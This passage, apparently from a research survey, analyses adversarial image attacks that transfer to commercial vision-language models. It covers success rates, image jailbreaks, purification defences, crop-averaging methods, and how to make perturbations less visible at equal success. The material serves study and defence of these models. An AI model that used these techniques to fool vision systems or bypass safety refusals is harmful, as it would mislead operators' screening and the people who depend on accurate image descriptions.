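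| Attack | What the amplified perturbation looked like | Success on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| CoA | Noise with no recognisable content | 9.6% |
| AnyAttack | Outline of a giraffe | 24.5% |
| M-Attack | Giraffe patterns over the whole image | 73.8% |
| PSI | Giraffe patterns on the shoes | 78.6% |

GPT-5 sometimes mentioned signs of the alteration in its answer, such as a horse overlaid on the picture. Yao and colleagues report that about 54% of AnyAttack's successful attacks and 26% of M-Attack's produced answers with warnings of this kind, such as "overlay", "artifact" or "noise pattern". In at least some of these cases, the model had arguably described the image correctly, because the image did contain a faint horse.

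### Is looking natural what matters?

Yao and colleagues propose a broader explanation. The surrogate and victim models were both trained on natural images, so they should respond similarly to images that look natural but may respond differently to strange ones. In their tests, the attack success rate on GPT-5 rose with the attacked image's naturalness score, from 14.7% in the lowest group to 36.2% in the middle group and 52.3% in the highest.

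This correlation is hard to interpret. The score comes from a classifier attached to the surrogates, so it partly measures how confidently a surrogate recognises the altered image. The comparison also pools images from different attacks, so the high-scoring group may contain more images from stronger attacks.

The same paper's tests of individual components are more informative. Yao and colleagues removed parts of PSI and measured the success rate and BRISQUE, a no-reference metric that gives lower scores to more natural-looking images. AdvDiffVLM is an older attack that also uses a diffusion model.

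| Version | Success on GPT-5 | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|
| Full PSI | 78.6% | 22.1 |
| No diffusion model, ε = 16 | 75.5% | 51.5 |
| No diffusion model, ε = 12 | 65.5% | 42.5 |
| Diffusion model, but one fixed matching goal | 22.8% | 22.3 |
| AdvDiffVLM | 13.1% | 22.6 |

Removing the diffusion model at ε = 16 made the images look much less natural but lowered the success rate by only 3 percentage points. Full PSI matches changing regions of the two images. Replacing this with one fixed goal left the images looking just as natural but cut the success rate by more than two thirds. A natural appearance, at least as BRISQUE measures it, is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. The content of the perturbation could still matter, since the versions without a diffusion model may also contain patterns from the target.

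If attacks transfer only by showing the target, shrinking the perturbation until nobody can see the target would also stop the attack from transferring. But some evidence suggests that a perturbation can transfer better without being easier to see. In Zhao and colleagues' viewing test, people picked AnyAttack's images as perturbed far more often than M-Attack's, yet M-Attack succeeds about three times as often on GPT-5. PSI also beats M-Attack on GPT-5 while scoring slightly better on LPIPS (0.192 against 0.209).

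None of these comparisons used perturbations small enough to be imperceptible. The perturbations in the viewing test had a budget of ε = 16, and Yao and colleagues judged stealth using image metrics and language models, without a controlled test on people. They also show a failure in which doughnut-like shapes were noticeable because the original picture was smooth. Amplifying the perturbations that fool Grok 4.7 at ε = 4 would show whether they contain target patterns too.

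### Perturbations that sway people

If perturbations carry content that vision systems share, they should also influence people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people tried to guess which labels a computer would give to adversarial images. For most of the images, their guesses were well above chance. People therefore see some of what the network responds to, although guessing the network's label correctly doesn't mean they would mislabel the image themselves.

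In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations that fool networks also fool people. They computed perturbations on an ensemble of ten networks and showed people each image for less than a tenth of a second. The perturbations shifted people's choices between two labels towards the one the attacker wanted. The result shows that people and networks share some sensitivity, but it has little bearing on invisible attacks because the budget was ε = 32, twice the usual maximum.

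In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues tested much lower perturbation budgets, from ε = 2 to ε = 16. They asked people which of two pictures looked more like a given thing, such as a cat. Even at ε = 2, people chose the picture perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance. The bias was modest, and people didn't start mistaking other objects for cats.

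The result at ε = 2 is evidence that invisibility and transfer don't strictly conflict. It suggests that a perturbation can contain content that both people and networks respond to, even when it is so small that a person warned to look for it probably couldn't identify the altered image. But slightly biasing a forced choice is a much weaker effect than making a model describe a different photograph, so invisibility and transfer could still conflict for targeted attacks.

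### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could treat an open vision-language model as the victim and run three attacks on the same images at ε = 1, 2 and 4: a white-box attack on each model separately, an ordinary transfer attack from the surrogates, and a joint attack that uses the gradients of both the surrogates and the victim.

If the joint attack succeeds on images where the transfer attack fails, a shared perturbation existed and the attacker couldn't find it. If the separate white-box attacks succeed but the joint attack keeps failing, there may be no shared perturbation. This second conclusion is weaker because the optimiser might have missed one, so researchers should repeat the joint attack with different starting points and methods. Only the companies could run the same test on their commercial models.

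A second stage could test whether perturbations must be visible to transfer. Researchers would try the perturbations from the joint attack on a new model that wasn't used to compute them, and show the perturbed images to warned inspectors, mixed with clean images. If inspectors can spot every perturbation that fools the new model, invisibility and transfer conflict. If some perturbations fool it while d′ stays near zero, imperceptible transfer is possible, and the remaining problem is finding such perturbations without the victim's gradients.

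## What makes commercial vision-language models harder to fool?

A surrogate encoder receives the attacker's image exactly as the attacker computed it, but a commercial model probably receives a slightly altered version because the service has to prepare each upload for its encoder. Several steps between the upload and the answer could weaken a small perturbation. Outsiders can't inspect these steps, so part of the table below is inferred from how open models work.

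| Step | How it could weaken a perturbation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing | Averages neighbouring pixels, so opposite changes cancel | Inferred |
| Tiling (cutting a large picture into pieces) | Moves the picture relative to the encoder's patch grid | Inferred, though tests on surrogates show that such shifts change the gradient |
| Compression | Rounds away faint detail | Inferred as a step, with a measured effect at ε = 16 |
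| Vision encoder | May differ from the surrogates in patch size and training | Inferred from success rates |
| Connecting layer, trained jointly with the language model | Converts the encoder's vectors in a way specific to one model | Documented for open models, inferred for commercial ones |
| Free-text answer | Can mention both pictures, or call the image blurry | Documented in published answers |

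### Resizing, tiling and the patch grid

Suppose a service halves a picture's width and height by averaging each block of two by two pixels. A perturbation at ε = 4 disappears if it raises two of the four values by 4 and lowers the other two by 4, because the average stays the same, but it survives in full if it raises all four by 4. When the signs are random and independent, averaging n pixels leaves a typical change of ε/√n. Shrinking the picture to a quarter of its width and height averages 16 pixels, which leaves a typical change of about 4 levels at ε = 16 but only 1 level at ε = 4.

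Attacks like M-Attack should lose less than this when an image is shrunk, because their perturbations contain patterns many pixels wide. The published tests may also have avoided the problem, since Li and colleagues used 224 by 224 pixel images, which a commercial model may not need to shrink. The reported success rates could therefore be too high for large photographs.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much image preparation can matter. The study gave the attacker the victim's recognition model and varied only the steps before it. It used 3,000 photographs of celebrities, three attacks with budgets of ε = 8 or 12, seven face detectors and four interpolation methods (formulas for computing new pixels when an image is resized). A mismatch in the face detector, which decides where to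 crop, cut the success rate by up to 78 percentage points, from 100% to 22%. A mismatch in the interpolation method made little difference.

Vision-language models don't normally crop to a face, so we can learn little about them from the size of this loss. But it suggests that where a system crops an image may matter more than how it resizes it. Attackers can also prepare for some of these differences. Croft and colleagues improved transfer by up to 27% by computing each perturbation over a mixture of detectors and interpolation methods.

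In a vision transformer, cropping a picture differently shifts the patch grid. Zhao and colleagues took pairs of random crops of the same picture and compared the surrogate's gradients where the crops overlapped. When the overlap was less than 80% of the crops' combined area, the cosine similarity between the gradients was under 0.1. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the gradient pattern stayed consistent when the crops overlapped heavily. So if a commercial model tiles or pads a picture, its gradient could align poorly with the surrogate's even if both use the same transformer.

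### Compression and purification

Zhao and colleagues recompressed M-Attack-V2's images at JPEG quality 75 before sending them to three models. JPEG compression splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most coarsely for the finest ones. The researchers also tested DiffPure, which adds random noise to a picture to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and fill in plausible detail. All these tests used ε = 16.

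| Treatment | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| Light purification (25 noise steps) | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| Strong purification (75 noise steps) | 7% | 6% | 8% |

(The first row comes from a separate experiment in the same paper, apparently with the same settings.)

JPEG compression noticeably lowered M-Attack-V2's success rate only on Gemini 2.5, so ordinary compression is unlikely to explain why some commercial models resist attacks at ε = 16. Light purification was a much better defense, and strong purification stopped nearly all of the attacks. After strong purification, M-Attack-V2 had hardly any advantage over AnyAttack, which succeeded on 3 to 7% of images.

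Zhao and colleagues did not test these treatments at ε = 4, but we can estimate their effect roughly from the amount of noise. With the usual schedule of 1,000 noise steps, light purification (25 steps) adds noise with a standard deviation of about 12 levels, and strong purification (75 steps) adds about 32. M-Attack-V2's perturbation has a root-mean-square size of about 11 levels at ε = 16, so the noise in strong purification was about three times as large. At ε = 4, the perturbation shrinks to about 3.6 levels, and even the noise in light purification would be about three times as large. Light purification might then remove most of the attack, though this comparison ignores the perturbation's pattern. JPEG compression should also remove a larger share of the perturbation at ε = 4, since rounding is more likely to erase a weaker change.

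Purification also alters clean images. Zhao and colleagues describe the strong version as close to regenerating the image, which could be a serious problem for small print, faces or X-rays. They report attack success rates but not how purification affects answers about clean images. The perturbations also don't appear to have been designed to survive purification, so an attacker who planned for it might succeed more often than the table shows.

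### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

The layer connecting the encoder to the language model is harder to study from outside, but open models give some evidence. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested image jailbreaks, which are images that make a model give harmful help it should refuse, on more than 40 open models. They computed each image to work for many different requests. Most of the models came from Prismatic, a suite whose models differ in known ways, such as their encoder, language model or training data.

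The images always worked on the models used to compute them. On one of these models, the score for harmful and useful answers reached about 87.5%. The images did not transfer as reliably to other models.

| Surrogates | Victim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One model, with 30 tried in turn | Any other model | Little or no transfer |
| Eight models together | Any model outside the eight | Little or no transfer |
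| One model | Same starting weights, extra training data | Score rose from about 15% to 40–60% |
| One model after one pass through its training data | Same model after three passes | Score of about 40%, against 30% without an attack |
| One model trained in a single stage | Same starting weights, trained in two stages | No transfer |
| Eight close relatives of the victim | The remaining relative | Score near the maximum, except on the two-stage model |

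These attacks failed even though they could set each pixel value to any of its 256 levels, so a tight limit on the perturbation can't explain the failures. Transfer didn't improve when the source and target models shared a vision encoder or a language model. Even training a model further on the same data removed most of an image's effect on it.

The most informative case is the two-stage model, which began with the same encoder, language model and connecting layer as the surrogate. Its first training stage changed only the connecting layer, and its second changed both that layer and the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that transfer depends critically on how visual information enters the language model.

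They also suggest that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. Their images had 786,432 adjustable values, so the number of possible images has nearly two million digits, compared with about 100 digits for the number of possible short texts in a well-known text jailbreak. The optimiser can then easily find an image that works only on the surrogates, which would explain why fooling eight models took about as many steps as fooling one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because many perturbations for image classifiers transfer even though they also have hundreds of thousands of adjustable values.

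Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transferable image attacks are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods, which they say might have given very different results. M-Attack, published the following year, succeeded on GPT-4o 95% of the time at ε = 16, but it had a different goal, which was only to change what the model described.

### Attacks on inputs and on internal representations

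Some of the same researchers later proposed an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025). They argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer because all models receive the same kind of input, while attacks on its internal vectors usually can't because each model arranges those vectors differently.

They illustrate this with two networks that give identical outputs. The first turns an input x into a vector φ(x) of length H and computes its output as w·φ(x), where w is a list of weights. The second rotates the vector and rotates the weights to match, so the output stays the same. Any change to x then affects both networks equally. But if the attacker adds a change δ directly to the internal vector, the effects are

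$$\text{first network: } w\cdot\delta\qquad\qquad \text{second network: } w\cdot Q\delta$$

where Q is a rotation that depends on how the second network arranges its vectors. If Q is random and δ is the best attack on the first network, the effect on the second is equally likely to help or hurt the attacker. Its average size, as a share of the effect on the first, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

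With H = 4,096, a plausible length for a language model's vectors, this is 1.2%. The problem is much like poor gradient alignment, but it arises inside the network.

Experiments on small classifiers gave the predicted result. Gupta and colleagues trained ten networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, changing only the random starting point. Pixel perturbations transferred between the networks, but most perturbations of the internal vectors didn't. The few that did were in the first layer, perhaps because the networks had less opportunity to diverge there.

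They then applied the idea to vision-language models. They treated a text attack as an attack on the input and a picture attack as closer to an internal one, because a picture reaches the language model only as vectors. Jailbreak texts computed on two Prismatic models transferred to others, with success rates from 0 to 100% depending on the model attacked. The researchers also compared the models' vectors for 100 small photographs. No two models had similar vectors just after the connecting layer, but by the last layer of the language model, the vectors were very similar in models built on the same language model.

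Gupta and colleagues also found more direct evidence that the connecting layer limits transfer. They skipped the encoder and connecting layer and changed the vectors that enter the language model, and these attacks transferred. The language models therefore shared the weakness, but a picture computed for one connecting layer didn't produce the necessary vectors when passed through another.

The theory doesn't work well as a general rule about images, since M-Attack changes only pixels and transfers to many commercial models. The results may differ because the two kinds of attack depend on different information. A jailbreak image has to produce vectors that make a particular language model write particular words, and those vectors may mean something else to another model. M-Attack makes the encoder's vectors resemble those of another photograph, without using the language model. Any useful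 connecting layer has to pass on what a photograph shows, so it passes on the false content too. This explanation is plausible, but neither group tested both kinds of attack on the same models.

If this is right, joint training with the language model protects mainly against attacks that try to control that model's exact behaviour. It would protect less against attacks that change what the picture seems to show, where differences between encoders should matter more.

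All these experiments used models with a separate encoder and connecting layer. Gupta and colleagues did not test early-fusion models, which process images and text in one network from the start, but they cite Rando and co-workers, who found that image jailbreaks also failed to transfer between such models. The similarity measures are only rough guides, and the comparison was possible only for models whose vectors had the same length. Commercial developers may also train the vision encoder together with the rest of the model, which would make it less similar to any public encoder.

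### Newer models are not always harder to fool

If general progress in AI made models resistant, attacks should succeed less often against each new generation. The table shows M-Attack's results at ε = 16, scored by both keyword matching and the judge's rating.

| Victim model | Judge's rating above 0.3 | At least one keyword | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 15% |
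| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 98% | 89% | 25% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 51% | 10% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 46% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 29% | 31% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 | 37% | 30% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 91% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78% | 75% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 33% |

OpenAI's models became much harder to fool between GPT-5 and GPT-6, while Anthropic's became much easier between Claude 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For example, M-Attack-V2's success rate fell from 100% on GPT-5 to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

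The tests used different judges, and the older models ran at temperature 0, which makes answers less random, while the newer ones ran with default sampling. Scoring can also change the results a lot. Yao and colleagues, for example, measured only 74% for M-Attack on GPT-5 with their own test set and method.

AttackVLM, the baseline for accidental keyword matches, helps check whether the change of judge affected the results. Its images matched at least one keyword 7 to 9% of the time on GPT-4o and 13 or 14% of the time on GPT-6 Astra. The newer tests seem to produce slightly more accidental matches, perhaps because the judge is more generous or the descriptions are longer, which makes the fall between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra more convincing. On Claude, accidental matches rose by about 10 points, while M-Attack's matches rose by 60. The change of judge probably doesn't explain either the fall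 between the GPT models or M-Attack's rise on Claude.

Success rates don't show why GPT-6 is harder to attack. OpenAI might have trained it on perturbed images, filtered its inputs or simply replaced the encoder. Success rates can also shift a lot without a deliberate defence. On Claude 3.7, Zhao and colleagues' success rate ranged from 5% to 70% depending only on which pair of surrogate models they used, a wider gap than the one between Claude 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic could have made its newer model easier to attack just by adopting an encoder that happens to resemble CLIP more closely, and GPT-6 could have become harder to attack because its encoder resembles CLIP less.

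### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning made almost no difference to M-Attack's success rate in Li and colleagues' tests at ε = 16, even though reasoning models generate intermediate text before they answer and so have a chance to notice that something is wrong with a picture. The attack succeeded 94% of the time on the reasoning model o1 and 95% on GPT-4o. It succeeded 35% of the time on Claude 3.7 with extended thinking and 37% without it, and 81% on the thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash and 78% on the ordinary one.

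Zhao and colleagues varied the reasoning effort within one model, GPT-5, which is a cleaner comparison.

| Attack and measure | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, judge's rating | 98% | 96% | 93% |
| M-Attack, at least one keyword | 89% | 85% | 80% |
| M-Attack-V2, judge's rating | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| M-Attack-V2, at least one keyword | 92% | 90% | 88% |

The keyword rates fall slightly as effort increases, so reasoning may help a little, but with 100 images, differences this small could easily be due to chance. M-Attack-V2 also succeeded on o3, another OpenAI reasoning model, 98% of the time. In some answers, o3 mentioned suspicious visual artefacts but still described the attacker's target image.

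Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning doesn't help because it happens only in text, while the reasoning and ordinary versions of a model have similar vision components. If the encoder's vectors represent the wrong picture, more reasoning starts from the wrong evidence. But o3's comments show that traces of the attack can reach the language model. The models in these tests only had to describe the image, and they might make better use of those traces if asked to check for tampering.

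Results on language models are more encouraging. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI let o1-preview and o1-mini use more computation for reasoning while under attack. In many cases the attack success rate fell towards zero, with important exceptions, even though the models had no adversarial training for these tasks.

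Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But they also found that longer reasoning makes the models less robust if attackers can access the intermediate reasoning.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation helps more when the attacked data resembles the model's training data, so models that are already fairly robust gain the most. This could explain the poor results on images, since an encoder that saw few adversarial perturbations in training would give the reasoning little useful information. If so, GPT-6 Astra might gain more from reasoning than GPT-5 does, because it starts out more resistant. Zhao and colleagues ran the GPT-6 models only at low effort, so their results can't test this.

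### Can operators count on the gap?

A company that screens uploads with one of these models can't rely on the low success rate of imperceptible attacks for security. Protection varies between models even at ε = 4, where M-Attack-V2 fools Grok 4.7 more than half the time. It may also disappear when the provider replaces the model. At ε = 16, for example, Claude 3.7 resisted most of M-Attack's images, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 resisted few of them.

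A low success rate per image can also understate the risk from an attacker who needs only one success. At ε = 4, M-Attack-V2 succeeds on GPT-6 Astra about 13% of the time. If an attacker can try ten pictures and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. Real outcomes won't be fully independent, since some pictures are easier to attack than others, but the attacker's chance is still much higher than 13%.

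Operators can measure their exposure by repeating the strongest published attacks at several perturbation budgets whenever the model changes. They could also send the model the original picture and a lightly purified copy, and have a person check the upload when the two descriptions disagree. Clean pictures would still get their normal answer, but each upload would need a second query and there would be some false alarms. The purification results suggest that this check would catch many attacks at ε = 16. On GPT-4o, however, most of M-Attack-V2's images would still fool the model after light purification, and the two descriptions might then agree on the wrong content.

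## Which ways of computing the perturbation transfer better?

Attackers can choose how they compute the perturbation, even though they can't change how a commercial model prepares and reads an image. The perturbation that works best on the surrogate is often not the one that works best on the victim.

### Fitting the surrogate too well

A perturbation overfits when it relies on quirks of the surrogate that other models don't share. In tests by Wang and colleagues at ε = 16, one-step FGSM fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 49% of images, and iterated FGSM fooled it on 99.6%. On seven classifiers the attacker had not used, one-step FGSM averaged 28.5% and the iterated version 19.6%. The one-step version did better on all seven, the same reversal described earlier for VGG-16.

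The same effect appears in attacks on vision-language models. Li and colleagues compared attacks that match whole images with attacks that match random crops. Matching the whole attacked image to the whole target image gave the highest similarity on the surrogates, as expected from an attack that maximises whole-image similarity, but the lowest success on the victims.

We can think of the surrogate's gradient as the sum of a part that also raises the victim's loss and a part specific to the surrogate. If the second part varies from one gradient to the next, combining several gradients will partly cancel it and keep the first. The classic methods differ mainly in where the extra gradients come from.

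| Family | Combines gradients from | Examples | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Successive steps of the attack | MI-FGSM | 2018 |
| Input transformations | Altered views of the image | DIM, TIM | 2019 |
| Flat regions | Nearby perturbations | RAP, CWA | 2022, 2024 |

Newer attacks outperform these three methods but still use the same ideas. None of the three can cancel a quirk that appears in every gradient of the surrogate, which is one reason to use several surrogates.

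### Momentum: averaging over steps

MI-FGSM, Dong and colleagues' momentum attack, keeps a running total g of the gradients and steps by the sign of the total:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla_x J(x_t)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t+\alpha\operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values stops one large gradient from dominating. The factor μ sets how quickly older gradients lose influence.

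Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value is +3, −1, −1 and +3 over four steps. Iterated FGSM moves the value up, down, down and up, so it ends where it began. The momentum attack with μ = 1 uses the running total, which is 3, 2, 1 and 4, so it moves the value up every time, in the direction of the average gradient.

In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, momentum raises the average success rate on the seven unseen classifiers from 19.6% to 34.3%, but it also makes the perturbation more visible. The attack takes ten steps of 1.6 levels each with a budget of 16, so a pixel value reaches the limit only if it moves in the same direction at every step, which momentum makes much more likely.

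### Transformations: averaging over views

DIM, the diverse inputs method, randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. If T_t is the random change at step t, the basic update is

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t+\alpha\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(f_s(T_t(x_t)),y))\big)$$

DIM perturbs the original image but gives the surrogate a different version of it at each step. A perturbation that works only when it lines up exactly with the surrogate's filters will fail on some of these versions. Combined with momentum, DIM has an average success rate of 50.9% on the seven unseen classifiers.

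TIM, the translation-invariant method, is designed to produce a perturbation that still works when the image shifts slightly. Computing a gradient for every shifted copy would be slow, so TIM approximates the result by blurring a single gradient with a bell-shaped filter. It averages 31.1% on the seven classifiers, slightly less than momentum alone. But against a classifier protected by DiffPure, the purification method from the previous section, TIM reaches 32.3%, compared with 13.3% for the momentum attack. Blurring removes the perturbation's finest detail, which is probably what purification removes most easily.

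OPS, a 2025 attack, combines a range of transformations with random perturbations. Its success rate averages 96.5% on the same seven classifiers and is still 88.9% against DiffPure. Purification may protect much less against a stronger attack than the M-Attack-V2 tests suggest. However, the OPS result is for untargeted attacks on a classifier at ε = 16.

Wang and colleagues found that several later attacks did worse than older ones in the same family, which they attribute to unfair comparisons in the original papers. Their own benchmark fixes the number of steps at ten for untargeted attacks, but some attacks compute many gradients per step, so part of their advantage may come from extra computation.

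### Flat regions: checking nearby perturbations

Suppose perturbation A gives the surrogate a loss of 10, but the loss drops to 2 if the perturbation changes slightly. Perturbation B gives a loss of 7, which stays at 6 or above under similarly small changes. A is better on the surrogate, but B is the safer choice if the victim's loss has a similar shape with its peaks in slightly different places.

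RAP, which stands for reverse adversarial perturbation, looks for points like B. It adds a second small change n that works against the attack, and maximises the loss that remains:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\min_{\|n\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_n}\;J\big(f_s(x+\delta+n),\,y\big)$$

At each step, the attacker first finds the n that lowers the loss most, then computes the gradient for δ at that point. The attacker uses n only for this calculation, so it doesn't appear in the finished image. RAP optimizes δ against the worst nearby point rather than averaging over all of them.

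RAP fools the seven unseen classifiers 58.4% of the time on average. MEF, a more recent method that estimates the worst case by sampling nearby points, averages 86.7%, the best result among the gradient-based attacks that Wang and colleagues tested. The difference is largest on ViT, the hardest classifier to fool, where RAP succeeds 24% of the time and MEF 68%.

CWA looks for regions that are flat on several surrogates at once. Its extension SSA-CWA, which also varies the image's frequency content, was an early attack on commercial vision-language models. Li and colleagues cite a 22% success rate for it on Google's Bard. On the six newer commercial models that Zhao and colleagues tested at ε = 16, SSA-CWA reached only 10 to 26%, while M-Attack reached 24 to 95%, so flatness doesn't seem to be enough for an attack to transfer well to these models.

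### How M-Attack matches random crops

M-Attack belongs to the transformation family but uses image embeddings instead of labels. At each of 300 steps, it takes a random crop of the attacked image, covering half to all of its area, and enlarges the crop to full size. It does the same with the target image. Each surrogate encoder turns both crops into embeddings, and the attack changes the pixels in the attacked image's crop to bring the embeddings closer together.

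Over many steps, every part of the attacked picture has to resemble some part of the target. The crops overlap most in the middle of the picture, so the changes there combine details from many steps. Whole-image matching tends to lose these local details.

Li and colleagues found that cropping the attacked image is essential, while cropping the target image makes only a marginal difference. Rotating or shifting the attacked image also works reasonably well, but randomly changing its colours doesn't. This suggests that a useful transformation has to move the picture relative to the encoder's patch grid. A colour change leaves every pixel in the same patch, so the perturbation can still depend on the exact position of the grid.

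### Why M-Attack's gradients disagree

Moving the patch grid also makes the gradients unstable. Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients from two overlapping crops can be almost at right angles. M-Attack makes this worse by also changing the target crop at every step. Averaged over 200 runs, the cosine between the gradients of successive steps was close to zero.

Such an attack moves each pixel value almost at random. If the direction were random at each step, 300 steps of 0.25 levels would typically move a value about 4 levels from where it started, and 300 steps of 1 level would move it about 17. This fits M-Attack's results on Gemini 3.8 Flash at ε = 16, where it succeeds 46% of the time with steps of 0.25 and 87% with steps of 1. M-Attack-V2 succeeds 90% and 95% of the time with the same step sizes, so it seems to keep a much steadier direction.

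M-Attack-V2 makes three changes to the computation. First, it takes ten crops of the attacked image at every step and averages their gradients.

Second, M-Attack-V2 crops the target less, keeping at least 90% of it in each crop. Cropping the target changes the attacker's goal, unlike cropping the attacked image, which changes the view the attacker is improving. For example, a small crop from a picture of a child eating cake might show only the tablecloth. M-Attack-V2 also retrieves two auxiliary images with similar content from a public photo collection. These images broaden the goal without changing it much.

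Third, it uses a form of momentum that also scales each pixel's step by the recent size of its gradient. Transformer gradients have sharp spikes, and the scaling keeps a few pixels from dominating.

### How much averaging can help

Zhao and colleagues write the gradient from one crop as μ + ξ. Here μ is the average gradient over all possible crops, and ξ is the part specific to this crop. If σ² is the variance of a single crop's gradient and ρ̄ is the average correlation between the crop-specific parts, the variance after averaging K crops is at most

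$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

The paper reports no value for ρ̄. Taking 0.05 as an illustration, ten crops give

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{10}+\frac{9}{10}\times 0.05\,\sigma^2=0.145\,\sigma^2$$

Averaging therefore removes at least 85% of the variance. Each additional crop lowers the bound on the remaining variance by less. The bound is 0.074σ² for 40 crops and never falls below 0.05σ², however many the attacker uses.

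The second term is better understood as error that the crops have in common. Zhao and colleagues interpret it as useful direction that the crops share, but in their model μ already contains that direction. One likely source of the error is the target crop. All ten crops in a step aim at the same target crop, so a misleading one would push all ten gradients the wrong way.

The same model roughly predicts how steady the attack becomes. If the crop-specific parts are independent and μ barely changes between steps, the cosine between successive gradients is about

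$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2/(K\|\mu\|^2)}$$

M-Attack-V2 raises this cosine from near zero to around 0.2. A cosine of 0.2 with ten crops implies about 0.02 with one, which is consistent with M-Attack's near-zero value. Averaging ten crops could therefore account for most of the improvement, though the less variable target side probably contributes too.

A steadier gradient on the surrogate doesn't guarantee transfer. The bound covers only how close the attacker gets to μ, the surrogate's average gradient, not whether following μ also raises the victim's loss.

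### Which of the changes matter?

Zhao and colleagues removed the changes one or two at a time, keeping ε at 16 and the surrogates the same. The table gives the share of images the judge rated above 0.3.

| Version of M-Attack-V2 | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 58% | 68% |
| One crop per step | 44% | 57% |
| One crop per step, no auxiliary images | 32% | 49% |
| Without the new momentum | 46% | 70% |

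Averaging crops and adding auxiliary images both seem to help transfer, and removing both reduces it the most. The momentum result is mixed, with a 12-point loss on one model and a 2-point gain on the other. All these differences are somewhat uncertain, because most are smaller than the 18-point spread between repeated runs on GPT-6 Luna.

Using more crops raises the success rate slowly, as expected from the variance bound. Going from 5 to 40 crops raises it from 62% to 70% on GPT-6 Astra and from 60% to 70% on GPT-6.1 Sol.

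Part of the improvement over M-Attack may come from extra computation. By the paper's formula, a step with ten crops and two auxiliary images takes about 17 times as much surrogate computation as a step of M-Attack. The paper reports that M-Attack-V2 does better after 100 steps than M-Attack does after 500, but those 100 steps take as much computation as roughly 1,700 steps of M-Attack. The difference in running time is smaller because a graphics card can process many crops at once. With only two crops, M-Attack-V2 took 24 seconds per image and M-Attack took 22. A comparison at equal computation would show how much of the gain comes from the method itself.

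### Comparing attacks at equal success

At a fixed perturbation budget ε, the strongest attacks tend to be the most visible. To test whether that comparison is fair, Dai and colleagues ran each attack at budgets from ε = 2 to ε = 32 and compared visibility at the same success rate.

The ranking then reversed. To reach an average success rate of about 50%, the momentum attack needed ε = 22, while MDCSMEF, which combines MEF with steps that shrink over time, needed only ε = 6. Stronger attacks also matched PGD's success rate at budgets much smaller than the ε = 16 that PGD used, and they scored better on the image metrics at those budgets. So the attacks that look worst at ε = 16 are usually the least visible for a given success rate.

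The success rates in this study are higher than the true transfer rates, because each average covers seven unseen classifiers plus the surrogate itself. PGD's reported average is 32%. If it always fools the surrogate, its average on the unseen models is

$$\frac{8\times 32\%-100\%}{7}\approx 22\%$$

Wang and colleagues report separate figures for the same seven classifiers and the same surrogate, and these support the correction. For DIM, the corrected figure and the average of their figures are both 50.9%. The correction doesn't change the order of the attacks when they all fool the surrogate nearly every time. But it matters a lot at small perturbation budgets, because an attack that always fooled the surrogate and never transferred would still have an uncorrected score of 12.5%.

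The idea also applies to commercial models. The table gives the ε at which M-Attack-V2 matches M-Attack's success at ε = 16, estimated by linear interpolation between the budgets Zhao and colleagues tested.

| Victim model | M-Attack's success at ε = 16 | ε at which M-Attack-V2 matches it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 7.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 6.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 14 |
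| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 7.7 |

On four of the five models, M-Attack-V2 needs less than half the other attack's budget to achieve the same success. People found the two attacks about equally noticeable at ε = 16, and halving the budget roughly halved d′ for M-Attack-V2. Its images should therefore be considerably harder to spot when the two attacks are equally successful, though a warned inspector could still spot them in most of these cases.

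### A penalty on pixels at the limit

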